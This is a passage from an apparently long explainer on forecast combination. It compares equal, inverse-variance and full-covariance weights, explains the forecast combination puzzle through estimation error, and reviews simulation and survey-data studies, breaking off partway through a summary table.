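The absolute advantage of full-covariance weights over equal weights is 0.56 in every row. Only the percentage changes, because the total MSE grows.

Inverse-variance weights are close to optimal when there is no shared shock. A moderate shock makes them worse because it raises all three variances by the same amount, so the weights reflect less of the difference in the forecasters' individual accuracy. When the shock has a standard deviation of 3, the total variances are 10, 14 and 14, and the best forecaster's weight falls from 71% to 41%. When the shock is very large, the weights are almost equal, but the choice of weights then hardly matters.

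The shared shock also raises the correlations between the total errors, to about 0.95 between the best forecaster and each of the others in the last row. In the two-forecast example, ignoring the covariance lost a lot of accuracy when the correlation was high, but the variances there stayed at 1 and 4 as the correlation rose. A large shared shock brings the variances closer together in proportion, which more than offsets the effect of the higher correlation. A high correlation between two forecasters' errors is therefore not enough to show that using their covariance would make the combined forecast much more accurate.

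Elliott expects the gains from better weights to be smallest for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as exchange rates, and for forecasts far into the future. If a series equals 0.9 times its value in the previous quarter plus a new shock, its unforecastable variance is three times as large four quarters ahead as one quarter ahead. If the errors specific to each forecast stay the same size, the percentage gain is therefore smaller at four quarters.

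A large number of forecasts has a similar effect. Elliott proves that, with a shared shock, the MSEs of the simple average and the optimal combination both approach the shock's variance as forecasts are added. Elliott and Liao give a later version of the result. Elliott's proof requires the largest eigenvalue of the individual errors' covariance matrix to stay below some limit K. This eigenvalue is the greatest variance obtainable from weights whose squares sum to one. The squares of m equal weights sum to 1/m, so averaging leaves at most K/m of variance from the individual errors. The optimal combination leaves no more than that, so the gap between the two MSEs also disappears as m grows.

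For example, suppose all forecasters share a shock with a variance of 1, and their individual errors have no covariances with each other. Half the forecasters have an individual variance of 1 and half a variance of 4. With ten forecasters, the simple average has an MSE of 1.25 and the optimal combination 1.16, a loss of about 8%. With a hundred, the MSEs are 1.025 and 1.016, a loss of under 1%. Without the shared shock, both MSEs would shrink towards zero as forecasters were added, but the simple average's would remain 56% higher however many there were.

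The eigenvalue condition fails if a fixed fraction of the forecasters share an additional error that the rest do not have, perhaps because those forecasters use the same model. Averaging cannot remove that error no matter how many forecasters are added, but the optimal weights can shift towards the forecasters without it.

### The worst case for averaging

Elliott also asked how much accuracy can be lost by averaging only a few forecasts. The loss can be any size if the covariance matrix is unrestricted, so Elliott assumed equal error variances, nonnegative correlations and nonnegative optimal weights. Elliott based the first two assumptions on a long-running survey of US professional forecasters.

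For three forecasts, averaging loses the most accuracy when two have uncorrelated errors and the third has a correlation of 1/2 with each. If each error variance is 1, averaging the first two gives an MSE of 0.5. The third forecast's covariance with that average is also 0.5, so its optimal weight is zero. Averaging all three gives an MSE of 0.556, a loss of 11%. For four forecasts, the maximum loss is 25%, which occurs when the third and fourth are identical. In both cases, the optimal combination drops some forecasts and averages the rest equally.

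This pattern follows from the restrictions. Elliott shows that, if none of the limits applied, the loss could be stationary only where the optimal weights are equal, and there it is zero. The greatest loss must therefore lie at the limits:

- The correlations among the retained forecasts are zero, which makes their average as accurate as possible without negative correlations.
- The dropped forecasts are perfectly correlated with each other, so the simple average counts the same error several times.
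- The correlation between a retained forecast and a dropped one is as high as it can be before the dropped forecast's weight turns negative. If a forecasts are retained, this is 1/a.

Elliott proves that this is the overall maximum for three and four forecasts. Elliott and Liao extend the solution to larger groups, taking as given the number of forecasts the best combination keeps and the correlations among the others. Losses can be much larger in these groups. In Elliott's calculations, the loss from averaging ten forecasts is 64% if the best combination keeps only two of them and 8% if it keeps nine.

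Elliott and Liao apply the restrictions to the individual errors and add a shared shock separately. If the shock has the same variance as each individual error, the maximum losses for three and four forecasts fall to 3.7% and 8.3%. With very many forecasts, the maximum loss under the same assumption depends on how many are near-copies that the best combination drops. It is about 4% if one fifth are such near-copies and more than 60% if four fifths are. Elliott and Liao consider so many near-copies unlikely, and a forecaster who noticed them could remove them without estimating a covariance.

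The errors of the retained forecasts are also likely to be correlated. In Elliott's three-forecast case, a correlation of 0.4 between the errors of the two retained forecasts reduces the loss from 11% to under 5%, even without a separate shared shock.

To find the typical loss under the restrictions, Elliott and Liao drew correlation matrices at random, with variances of 1 for both the shared shock and the individual errors. For four forecasts, the average MSE was 1.535 with equal weights and 1.512 with the optimal weights. For seven, it was 1.427 and 1.404. In both cases equal weights raised the MSE by only about 1.5%, and a forecaster who has to estimate the optimal weights can easily lose that much to estimation error.

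### How much depends on the restrictions

Because these results assume equal variances, they apply to inverse-variance weights as well as equal weights. But the assumption also excludes the case where the two-forecast example showed a large loss, so the results give little reassurance to someone combining a good forecast with a much worse one that makes similar mistakes.

Excluding negative correlations matters less for most applications. If two out of three forecasters made exactly opposite errors, averaging those two would leave no error, while the simple average of all three would still include the third forecaster's error. Armstrong describes negatively related errors as rare in practice. However, Elliott and Liao need the individual errors to have no negative correlations, and a shared shock can hide negative correlations when only total errors are examined. To remove the shock, they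 estimate what was forecastable with a simple statistical model, and the remaining correlations are still positive. But the model's mistakes enter every forecaster's estimated individual error, which tends to push the correlations up.

The ban on negative weights is the biggest reason the losses are small. When Elliott and Liao repeated the random draws without the ban, keeping equal variances and non-negative correlations, the average MSE for four forecasts was 1.578 with equal weights and 1.474 with optimal weights. For seven forecasts, it was 1.469 with equal weights and 1.313 with optimal weights. The loss from averaging rose from about 1.5% to 7% for four forecasts and 12% for seven.

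Similar variances and positive correlations do not imply that the optimal weights are non-negative, so Elliott adds this as a restriction and justifies it by the good record of the simple average. This is partly circular, because the argument is meant to explain that record.

The conclusion changes quickly when the restriction is dropped, as the group of five equally accurate forecasts without a separate shared shock shows. If the fifth forecast has a correlation of 0.25 with each of the other four, its optimal weight is zero and averaging all five raises the MSE by 12% over the optimum. This is the worst case for a group of five in which the optimal weights keep four. At a correlation of 0.3, the fifth forecast's optimal weight is slightly negative and averaging all five raises the MSE by 20%. At 0.4, the optimal weights are 1/3 on each of the first four forecasts and −1/3 on the fifth,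 with an MSE of 0.200. Averaging all five gives 0.328, 64% above the optimum, and averaging only the first four gives 0.250, still 25% above it.

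## Why do estimated covariances often make the combined forecast worse?

Full-covariance weights never do worse than the simple average when the covariances are known, but they often do worse when the covariances are estimated. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after combining forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the simple average was among the best performers in that study, along with other rules that adapted little to the data.

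The puzzle extends beyond covariances, since the underperforming methods include some whose weights change over time. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, describes the narrower pattern that combinations ignoring the correlations between forecast errors often beat those that try to estimate the optimal weights.

### The cost of estimating the weights

Suppose the error variances and the covariance of two forecasts never change, and a forecaster estimates the best weight from T past periods by least squares. The estimate will miss the best weight by some amount. The extra MSE is the square of that miss times D, the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In least-squares theory the average squared miss is about V/(T × D), where V is the MSE at the best weight. Multiplying the two makes D cancel:

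average extra MSE ≈ [V / (T × D)] × D = V/T

Each additional forecast adds one free weight and another V/T to the MSE. With m forecasts, **estimating full-covariance weights therefore raises the MSE by about (m − 1)/T of its optimal level.** Elliott and Liao compare this increase with the gain from optimal weights. They describe the increase as the best case for least squares because its derivation assumes a constant covariance matrix.

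With two forecasts and 20 past periods, estimating the covariance raises the combined forecast's error variance by about 5%. For the pair with error variances of 1 and 1.21 and a correlation of 0.8, ignoring the covariance raises it by less than 2%, so estimating the covariance makes the combined forecast worse. For the pair with variances of 1 and 4 and the same correlation, ignoring the covariance raises it by 64%, so estimating is much better. The first pair would need more than 60 past periods, or over fifteen years of quarterly data, before estimating the covariance was better than ignoring it.

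The rule is an approximation for long records. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent from one period to the next, the exact proportional increase in expected squared error from estimating the weights is (m − 1)/(T − m), which rises quickly as m approaches T. For 20 forecasts and 40 quarters, the approximation gives 48% and the exact formula gives 95%.

Clemen and Winkler's GNP study used four models and 20 quarters, for which the exact increase in MSE from estimation error is 19%. If the simple average was close to optimal for those models, using it instead of the estimated weights should have lowered the MSE by about 16%. The actual reduction was 17.6%, so estimation error alone could account for most of it.

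Elliott and Liao stress that estimation error can explain the puzzle only where optimal weights would improve little on the simple average. In their random draws for four forecasts with non-negative weights, the simple average was about 1.5% worse than the optimum. If estimation error makes the combined forecast worse by a fraction 3/T, estimating the weights would become worthwhile only with more than about 200 quarters of stable data.

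### Why inverse-variance weights vary less

A forecaster who ignores covariances still has to estimate the variances, so inverse-variance weights contain estimation error too. For two equally accurate forecasts with an error correlation of r, the usual large-sample approximations give these standard deviations for the estimated weight:

- full-covariance: √[(1 + r) / (4(1 − r)T)]
- inverse-variance: √[(1 − r²) / (4T)]

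Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so the best weight on each is 0.5. With 20 past errors from each forecast, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.34 using the full covariance matrix and 0.07 using inverse variances. Full-covariance estimates of 0.2 or 0.8 would be common, while most inverse-variance estimates would lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

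Errors that the forecasters share make the full-covariance weights more sensitive to estimation error than the inverse-variance weights. A large shared shock raises both estimated variances, so their ratio, which determines the inverse-variance weights, changes little. The full-covariance formula subtracts the covariance from each variance. When the correlation is high, these differences are small relative to the variances and covariance, so a modest error in any of those estimates changes the weights considerably.

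In this example, estimating the inverse-variance weight raises the MSE by (1 − r)²/T of its optimal value. At a correlation of 0.8, the increase is 0.2%, compared with 5% for the full-covariance weight. The inverse-variance weight has this advantage only when the errors are positively correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the two increases are the same, and if they are negatively correlated, the inverse-variance weight is noisier.

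### When the errors are almost the same

The table shows how the full-covariance weight on the better of two forecasts changes when the estimated correlation is wrong by 0.03. The error variances are 1 and 1.21, and the forecaster knows both.

| True correlation | Weight if the estimate is 0.03 too low | Weight if the estimate is right | Weight if the estimate is 0.03 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
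| 0.20 | 0.557 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 2.44 |

At the lower correlation, the mistake makes no practical difference. At the higher one, it can move the weight by more than 1. With 20 past errors and a true correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.02, so an estimate that is off by 0.03 is not unusual. An estimate of 0.98 would raise the MSE to 14% above the optimum, compared with 9% for equal weights and about 1% for an estimate of 0.92.

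Errors in the estimated variances also change the weight. When all three estimates contain errors, the weight's standard deviation is about 0.64 at a true correlation of 0.95. The average loss of accuracy is still about 5%, because D cancels in the formula. Forecasts whose errors are this similar are usually close together. The typical gap in this example is 0.35, so a weight that is wrong by 0.64 adds an error of only 0.22.

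If the forecasts are 2 apart, the same mistake adds an error of 1.28. Unstable weights are therefore most dangerous when forecasters who usually agree suddenly disagree. In the 1986 case where the combined forecast predicted a severe contraction, DRI's forecast was more than four percentage points below each of the others.

### The case for neglecting covariances

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in weights estimated from a limited record. In the simplest case, the best weights for two forecasts are equal. The error of the estimated combination is then the error of the simple average plus the mistake in the weight times the difference between the forecasts. Because the simple average is optimal, its error is uncorrelated with this extra term, apart from chance, so the term can only raise the expected MSE.

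Smith and Wallis supported this explanation with a small simulation study and a reappraisal of Stock and Watson's forecasts from leading indicators, which are series that tend to turn before the economy does. Their simulations and a large-sample formula for the variance of the weight also supported the old advice to ignore covariances.

Smith and Wallis conclude, as quoted by Claeskens and colleagues, that a simple average should be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights. If a forecaster does estimate the weights, it is better to ignore the covariances and use inverse MSEs than to use Bates and Granger's optimal formula or its regression version. Smith and Wallis thought the difference in accuracy was small, however, and wrote that the simple average's gain in the Stock and Watson example had "no practical significance".

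As Wallis pointed out in 2011, the first conclusion depends on the competing forecasts having similar error variances, as they often do. The squared bias from imposing equal weights is then smaller than the variance from estimating better ones. The advice to ignore covariances needs a similar condition. It is sound for two similar forecasts and 20 past errors, but with variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, ignoring the covariance would put the MSE 64% above the optimum, whereas estimating the weights would add about 5%.

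### Treating the weights as random

Bates and Granger derived the optimal weights as if they were fixed numbers, and forecasters then replaced them with estimates. Claeskens and colleagues argue that the theory should account for estimation from the start, because estimated weights vary from sample to sample.

Estimated weights can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts. For two forecasts, the bias equals the covariance between the weight on forecast 1 and the difference f₁ − f₂. Suppose forecast 1 is above forecast 2 by 2 half the time and below it by 2 the other half. If its weight is 0.7 when it is higher and 0.3 when it is lower, the combination is always 0.4 above the simple average. The simple average is unbiased, so the combination is too high by 0.4 on average. Weights and forecasts can be correlated in this way when a researcher estimates both from the same data. Adding a constant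 to the combination can offset the bias.

The other consequence is extra variance. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the variance of the combination is the fixed-weight variance, calculated at the average weight, plus

variance of the weight × variance of (f₁ − f₂)

This is the same loss of accuracy as before, but without the assumption that the forecaster used least squares. Dependence adds more terms, which can change which average weight is best and, in unusual cases, even lower the variance. But the guarantee from the fixed-weight theory no longer holds, so the combination may be less accurate than the simple average or even than a single forecast.

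Claeskens and colleagues followed one of Smith and Wallis's simulation designs, in which each value of a series depended on the previous two values and a random shock. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They gave both forecasts their true coefficients, so the only estimation error was in the weights, which they estimated from 30 observations. They repeated the exercise a million times for each choice of parameters. Four cases appear here, with the error variances and correlations that those parameters imply.

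| Error variances | Error correlation | MSE, equal weights | MSE, estimated inverse-variance weights | MSE, estimated full-covariance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 and 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 1.96 and 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 1.01 and 1.25 | 0.91 | 1.077 | 1.068 | 1.049 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 0.46 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In all four cases, estimating the full-covariance weights raised the MSE to between 3.6% and 3.9% above what the true weights would achieve. The simple rule of 1/T gives 3.3%. The gain from using the true weights instead of equal weights differed across the cases. In the first row there was no gain, so estimating the covariance only increased the MSE. In the second, the gain just offset the increase from estimation, and inverse-variance weights did best. Full-covariance weights did best in the last two rows.

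The simulations support the part of the theory about variance. The bias was negligible in every case, so there is little reason to worry about it, at least in this design.

### When the best weights change

So far we have assumed that the variances and covariances are constant. If they change, so do the best weights. Elliott and Liao point out that a regression then estimates the average of the best weights over the whole record, which may not be right for the next forecast. Using only recent data reduces this problem but leaves fewer observations, which increases estimation error.

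Sampling error alone can cause large swings in the estimated weights even when the best weights have not changed, as the example with a correlation of 0.95 shows. Sampling error may also account for much of the instability that Kang reported in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*.

Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, study a more specific kind of change, a sudden shift in the average level of a variable. In their simulations, the outcome depends on two variables, and each of two forecasting models leaves one out. They estimate the models and weights from 20 observations. In some experiments, they move the mean of one variable by two standard deviations just before the forecast.

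The table gives three of their comparisons. The error correlations are approximate and describe the models before any shift.

| Shift | Error correlation | MSE, equal weights | MSE, full-covariance weights | MSE, covariances ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Two standard deviations | −0.4 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Two standard deviations | +0.8 | 5.38 | 4.13 | 5.02 |

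In the second row, the shift made one model's forecast too high by 2.25 on average and the other's too low by 2.00. Equal weights cancelled these errors almost completely. The second model had the better record, so it received 61% of the weight with full covariances and 65% without covariances, which left more of its error in the combined forecast. In the third row, both models' forecasts were too low, so averaging could not cancel the errors. The full-covariance weights were about 1.11 and −0.11, and they still did best.

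Shifts can therefore explain why equal weights sometimes beat estimated ones, but they are not a general reason to leave out covariances. In the one comparison of these three that the simple average won, ignoring covariances made the estimated weights worse. The forecast errors in that comparison were also negatively correlated, which is rare among real forecasts.

Hendry and Clements describe another way estimated weights can fail. A model may have a good record only because the kind of shift that would damage it has not yet happened. Estimation then gives that model more weight just before it fails, while the simple average limits its influence.

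### Which forecasts enter the comparison

Qian and colleagues accept that estimation error matters but think the usual account of the puzzle is incomplete. They distinguish two tasks, which they call combining for adaptation and combining for improvement. In the first, one forecast is already about as good as any combination could be, but nobody knows which one. In the second, the forecasts contain different information, so a combination can beat them all. A method designed for one task may do badly at the other, so a researcher who ignores the distinction may compare the simple average with an unsuitable method and overrate the average.

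Their example of the first task combines two forecasts, one from the correct model and one that is just the historical average. The best method was AFTER, which gives more weight to forecasts with good records and is designed to match the best one. A regression on the two forecasts did worse than the simple average only when the outcome was hard to predict.

In the second task, the outcome is the sum of two independent influences of equal size, plus noise, and each forecast captures one influence. Equal weights are optimal among weights that sum to one, but the simple average includes only half of each influence. The best unrestricted weights are one on each forecast, which adds the two influences together. When the outcome was fairly predictable, a regression without the sum-to-one constraint produced weights close to these and beat the simple average. When the outcome was hard to predict,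 estimation error made the regression less accurate than the simple average.

Selecting forecasts before combining them can also favour the simple average. Researchers often discard weak models first, and professional forecasters presumably do some of this before publishing. The remaining forecasts are then similar in accuracy, so equal weights are hard to beat.

To test the effect of selection, Qian and colleagues built 20 regression models of different sizes and combined only the best of them. In one setting, they found the following MSEs relative to the simple average of the same models:

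| Models kept | Inverse-variance weights | Regression weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.017 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 1.056 | 0.966 |
| 16 | 0.996 | 1.151 | 0.945 |

With two models, all the methods performed similarly. As more models were added, AFTER became more accurate than the simple average, while the regression became less accurate because it had more weights to estimate. Inverse-variance weights stayed within half a percent of the simple average throughout. In other simulations, adding a useless forecast or a copy of an existing one made the simple average worse but barely changed AFTER. Qian and colleagues therefore dispute that the simple average is robust.

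They also suspect some publication bias, since researchers have less reason to draw attention to the simple average when it does badly. They do not estimate the size of this bias.

### Estimating the models and weights together

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, look for the cause in how the models are estimated before they are combined. Researchers who build their own models usually estimate each one separately and then estimate the weights. Frazier and colleagues recommend choosing the model coefficients and weights together to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible.

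In the example with two influences, models estimated separately each give their own influence a coefficient of one, so the simple average captures half of each influence. If the models were estimated jointly with equal weights, each coefficient would be two. Each model would forecast worse on its own, but their average would capture both influences in full. Similarly, Kang had found in simulations that forecasts from a single composite model were generally more accurate than combinations of separate forecasts when the researcher knew the underlying models.

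Frazier and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, joint estimation beats both the usual two-step combination and the equally weighted one in large samples. They also revisited a published study that forecast probability distributions for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The puzzle appeared for some types of model under two-step estimation, and joint estimation removed it.

Their second argument is that when researchers estimate the models first, uncertainty about the coefficients can hide the effect of different weights in the statistical tests used to compare combinations. In simulations, Frazier and colleagues tested equal weights against estimated weights when the best weight was 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for estimation and half for testing, the test detected the advantage of the better weights less than half the time. Researchers who keep the simple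 average unless a test rejects it will therefore keep it too often.

### Where the explanations conflict

A longer record should help full-covariance weights if estimation error is the main problem, but old data may do harm if the best weights keep changing. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose behaviour changed after 50 periods and again after 100, and combined forecasts from six models. The figures are again MSEs relative to the simple average.

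| Past errors used | Inverse-variance weights | Regression weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.005 | 1.026 | 1.047 |
| Last 40 | 0.992 | 1.060 | 0.991 |
| Last 20 | 0.980 | 1.64 | 0.952 |

With the full record, all three methods were less accurate than the simple average. Dropping old errors helped inverse-variance weights and AFTER, but it hurt the regression, which had too few observations left to estimate its weights. The figure of 1.64 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.42. A changing environment thus gives forecasters another reason to ignore covariances, because rules with less to estimate can work with a short, recent record.

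Claeskens and colleagues find that errors in the weights have a substantial effect, while Frazier and colleagues show that estimating the weights adds no variability to the usual test statistic "at first-order", meaning in the terms that dominate in large samples. These results are compatible because the penalty for estimating the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/T, whereas the random variation in a measured MSE shrinks only with the square root of the number of periods. A test on a typical record can therefore fail to detect a real penalty of 4%.

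Tests with low power explain why researchers so often fail to show that estimated weights are better, but not why the simple average so often has the lower MSE, because a test's power does not affect the MSEs it compares. One of the other explanations must account for the simple average's lower MSE.

Joint estimation also requires access to the models. A central bank that combines its own models can re-estimate them together, but someone who combines survey answers or purchased forecasts cannot.

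## On which data have full-covariance weights won or lost?

Recent papers still treat it as well known that estimated full-covariance weights perform poorly. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), for example, describes estimated optimal weights as often worse than an equal average. The evidence depends heavily on how many forecasts a study combined, how long a record it had and which simple rule it used for comparison.

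Surveys of economists are convenient evidence because they contain many people's forecasts of the same quantity over decades. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and asks private economists every quarter for forecasts of output, inflation, unemployment and other variables. Forecasters often join, skip rounds or leave, so covariances are harder to estimate than variances. A researcher can estimate one forecaster's error variance from every round that forecaster answered, but can estimate the covariance of two forecasters' errors only from the rounds that both answered.

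### Three forecasters at a time

Elliott and Liao dealt with the gaps by working with groups of three forecasters. They used every group whose members had all forecast real GDP for the survey in more than 40 of the same quarters, consecutive or not, between the end of 1968 and the end of 2019. There were 6,648 such groups. For each one, they compared the MSE of the simple average with that of full-covariance weights, both in sample (on the quarters used to estimate the weights) and out of sample.

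In sample, full-covariance weights necessarily beat the simple average in every triplet, because they minimise the squared error on those quarters. Out of sample, the simple average won in about half of the triplets, and the gap between the two rules varied much more across triplets than in sample.

The 6,648 triplets are far from independent, because the same forecasters appear in many of them and their errors come from the same recessions and recoveries. Thirty-six forecasters are enough to form 7,140 triplets.

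An earlier version of the exercise, in Elliott's 2011 paper, used forecasts from 1980 onwards and accepted shorter records. It included every set of three forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common, 9,015 triplets in all. Elliott estimated the weights on the first two thirds of each record and tested them on the last third. The simple average beat the estimated weights in 64% of the triplets.

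A triplet with the minimum of 15 quarters had ten for estimation. If errors are independent over time, estimating m = 3 weights from T = 10 quarters of past errors raises the expected MSE by 29%, according to the exact formula (m − 1)/(T − m). With the same split, a triplet with 40 quarters would have about 27 for estimation, and the increase would be about 8%. The longer records are a plausible reason why full-covariance weights did better in the later exercise, although the two exercises also cover different years.

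Elliott also ranked full-covariance weights and the simple average against a third rule, which averages whichever subset of the three forecasters did best in the past. Full-covariance weights were the most accurate of the three rules in 28% of the triplets and the least accurate in 59%. The simple average came first in 45% and last in 29%. In nine triplets, though, the simple average's out-of-sample MSE was more than three and a half times that of full-covariance weights. But the shortest records left only five quarters for the test, few enough that a large win can easily be luck.

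### Why this survey favours the simple average

Elliott calculated the correlation between forecast errors for 1,229 pairs of forecasters. Only one correlation was negative, few were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. Even with Elliott and Liao's estimate of the shared shock removed, the correlations for pairs with at least 40 quarters in common ranged from roughly 0.4 to almost 1, and most were high.

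The two forecasters in a pair also tended to have similar error variances. Any advantage of full-covariance weights in a triplet must therefore come from differences among the three correlations, or from small differences in accuracy that high correlations magnify.

Part of this similarity probably reflects who stays in the survey. Elliott suspects that very poor forecasters stop responding. Requiring more than 40 shared quarters narrows the group further, to people who kept answering for at least ten years. A company that combines a good model with two bad ones would not see this similarity.

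Neither exercise included inverse-variance weights. With variances this similar, those weights would probably have been close to equal, so the survey is poorly suited to comparing the two simple rules.

### The three rules in one simulation

Elliott and Liao did compare all three rules in simulations, using their random draws and worst cases for equally accurate forecasters. They estimated the weights from 100 past errors. The inverse-variance rule used each forecaster's MSE. These are some of the average out-of-sample MSEs:

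| How they chose the correlations | Forecasts | Full-covariance weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no negative optimal weights | 4 | 1.559 | 1.536 | 1.534 |
| At random, with no negative optimal weights | 7 | 1.495 | 1.428 | 1.427 |
| At random, with negative optimal weights allowed | 4 | 1.520 | 1.580 | 1.578 |
| At random, with negative optimal weights allowed | 7 | 1.398 | 1.470 | 1.469 |
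| Worst case for averaging, where the best combination keeps two forecasts | 5 | 1.563 | 1.655 | 1.655 |

Full-covariance weights lost in the first two rows and won in the other three. All five rows used the same number of past errors, so the result depended on how much could be gained by using the true covariances. Inverse-MSE weights never differed from equal weights by more than 0.002, because all the forecasters were equally accurate by design.

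The simulations also show that win counts can hide differences in average MSE. In the design with no negative optimal weights, the simple average beat the estimated full-covariance weights in only 50% to 54% of the draws. But its average MSE was 1.6% lower with four forecasts and 4.5% lower with seven, so the full-covariance weights' losses must have been larger than their gains. The simple average could therefore have a lower average MSE in the real survey even though the win rate there was "about half".

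Waiting for more data would not help a typical group of survey forecasters much. Elliott and Liao examined seven forecasts with no negative optimal weights. They found that the expected loss from estimation exceeded the gain from optimal weights in nearly all draws with 100 past errors and in 90% of draws with 200. A forecaster who had answered every round of the US survey from its start to the end of 2019 would have had 205 past errors.

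Estimated weights can beat the simple average even on shorter records if the gain from optimal weighting is large. In a separate simulation in the 2011 paper, Elliott combined four equally accurate forecasts using weights estimated from 40 past errors. When the simple average was optimal, its MSE was 7% lower than that of the estimated weights. In two cases where the simple average was 12.5% worse than the true optimum, its MSE was 5% higher than that of the estimated weights. In a case where it was 20% worse than the optimum, its MSE was 12% higher.

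### Six forecasters of unequal quality

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, used the same survey's unemployment forecasts for 2000 to 2019. They chose six forecasters who answered at least 70 of the 80 rounds and filled the gaps with each person's earlier forecasts. They re-estimated the full-covariance weights every quarter from all the data to date and scored the forecasts from 2006 onwards.

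These six forecasters differed in accuracy much more than the pairs in the GDP studies, with MSEs ranging from 0.156 to 0.368. The simple average had an MSE of 0.1563, almost the same as the best forecaster's, and full-covariance weights had an MSE of 0.1613, about 3% worse. Over 56 quarters, that difference could easily be due to chance.

With six forecasts and errors independent from one quarter to the next, the exact formula implies an average estimation penalty of about 13% as the record grew from about 24 quarters to 79. The actual errors were strongly related between quarters, so this figure is only a rough guide. Still, the small size of the loss suggests that the true full-covariance weights would have beaten the simple average, and that estimation error offset that advantage.

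Liu and Vasnev did not test inverse-variance weights, which here would have differed from equal weights, ranging from 9% for the worst forecaster to 21% for the best if calculated from the MSEs for the scored period. The simple average's MSE and the six individual MSEs imply an average error covariance of about 0.145. If every pair of forecasters had this covariance, the inverse-variance combination would have had an MSE of about 0.152, nearly 3% below the simple average's. This estimate is rough, because it uses hindsight and assumes equal covariances, which cannot be quite right. But it shows that the simple average's win over full-covariance weights does not settle whether a forecaster should also ignore the variances.

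Liu and Vasnev focus on a different improvement. The combined forecast tends to miss in the same direction for several quarters in a row, so they add half of its last error to the next forecast. This reduced the MSE of the simple average from 0.156 to 0.080 and that of the full-covariance combination to 0.092. Estimating the weights and the correction together gave 0.083. Allowing for persistent errors therefore mattered much more than the choice of weights, and the simple average still had the lowest MSE.

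A forecaster could not have obtained all of that improvement at the time, because the correction for next quarter's forecast needs this quarter's outcome, which is not yet published. Liu and Vasnev tried two substitutes on the average of the whole survey panel, for 1969 to 2025 excluding the pandemic years. The best fixed correction lowered the root MSE for unemployment by 5% when it used the panel's own estimate of the current quarter, and by 1% when it used the most recent published error.

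### Studies with many forecasts

Stock and Watson (2004) combined far more forecasts in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, the study that named the forecast combination puzzle. They used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999 and made a separate forecast from each of up to 73 predictors per country, such as interest rates and share prices. The individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they were less accurate than an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values. Combinations often beat the autoregression, and the mean and other rules that reacted little to recent performance did best.

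This is evidence against adjusting weights quickly, and it bears only indirectly on covariances. One of Stock and Watson's rules, as Wang and colleagues describe it, makes each weight depend inversely on the forecast's past squared errors, with recent errors counting more, so it ignores covariances. Estimating the full covariance matrix without restrictions would hardly have been feasible, because 73 forecasts have 2,701 variances and covariances and the whole data set spans 164 quarters. Even if the weights had been estimated on all 164 quarters, the exact formula implies that estimation error would have raised the MSE by about 79%.

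Other studies from the same period had similar results. Wang and colleagues report that Chan, Stock and Watson (1999) tried a wide range of methods and found that least-squares weights performed very poorly when there were many forecasts. Elliott summarises an earlier comparison by Stock and Watson of 49 forecasting methods on many US series, in which the mean and median of the forecasts worked best.

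In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many combination rules on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which started in 1999. The rules included least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, which use covariances, and weights based on past performance, which do not. For GDP growth and unemployment, only a few of the rules beat the simple average out of sample.

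For inflation, Genre and colleagues found stronger evidence that other rules could improve on the simple average, but they qualified it after allowing for the number of rules they had compared. When a researcher tests many rules on one short record, a few will probably beat the average by luck, and the survey had run for fewer than 60 quarters when the paper appeared.

Another study of the same survey was more favourable to optimal weights. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, computed weights that minimise the MSE for growth and inflation, and found this workable even with many forecasts, as long as they constrained the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the constraints kept the weights non-negative and made them sum to one. Wang and colleagues also describe two 1992 studies, by Gunter and by Aksu and Gunter, that compared the simple average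 with several regressions. The regression with non-negative weights was at least as accurate as the simple average and better than the other regressions, including the one that only makes the weights sum to one and so gives full-covariance weights.

### Longer records

These studies all use quarterly economic data, where even forty years yields only 160 errors. Forecasters of electricity demand, wind speed or share-price volatility can collect 1,000 daily errors in under four years. With four forecasts and 1,000 independent errors, the expected loss from estimating full-covariance weights is only 0.3%, so even a small gain from the true covariances would justify estimating them.

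Daily forecast errors are often correlated from one day to the next, so 1,000 of them may contain much less information than 1,000 independent errors. The best weights may also change over four years. Even so, if full-covariance weights lost on 20 or 40 quarters of GDP forecasts, that is not a good reason to ignore covariances in a daily series this long.

### The comparisons side by side

The three direct tests on the US survey compare full-covariance weights only with equal weights, so none of them separates the effect of covariances from that of variances. The table includes Clemen and Winkler's 1986 GNP study because it tested both simple rules. The studies with the fewest forecasts relative to the length of the record come first.

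| Study and data | Forecasts combined | Length of record | Spread of accuracy | Simple rule tested | More accurate out of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and Liao, US GDP | 3 | More than 40 shared quarters | Small | Equal weights | Each rule in about half of the triplets |
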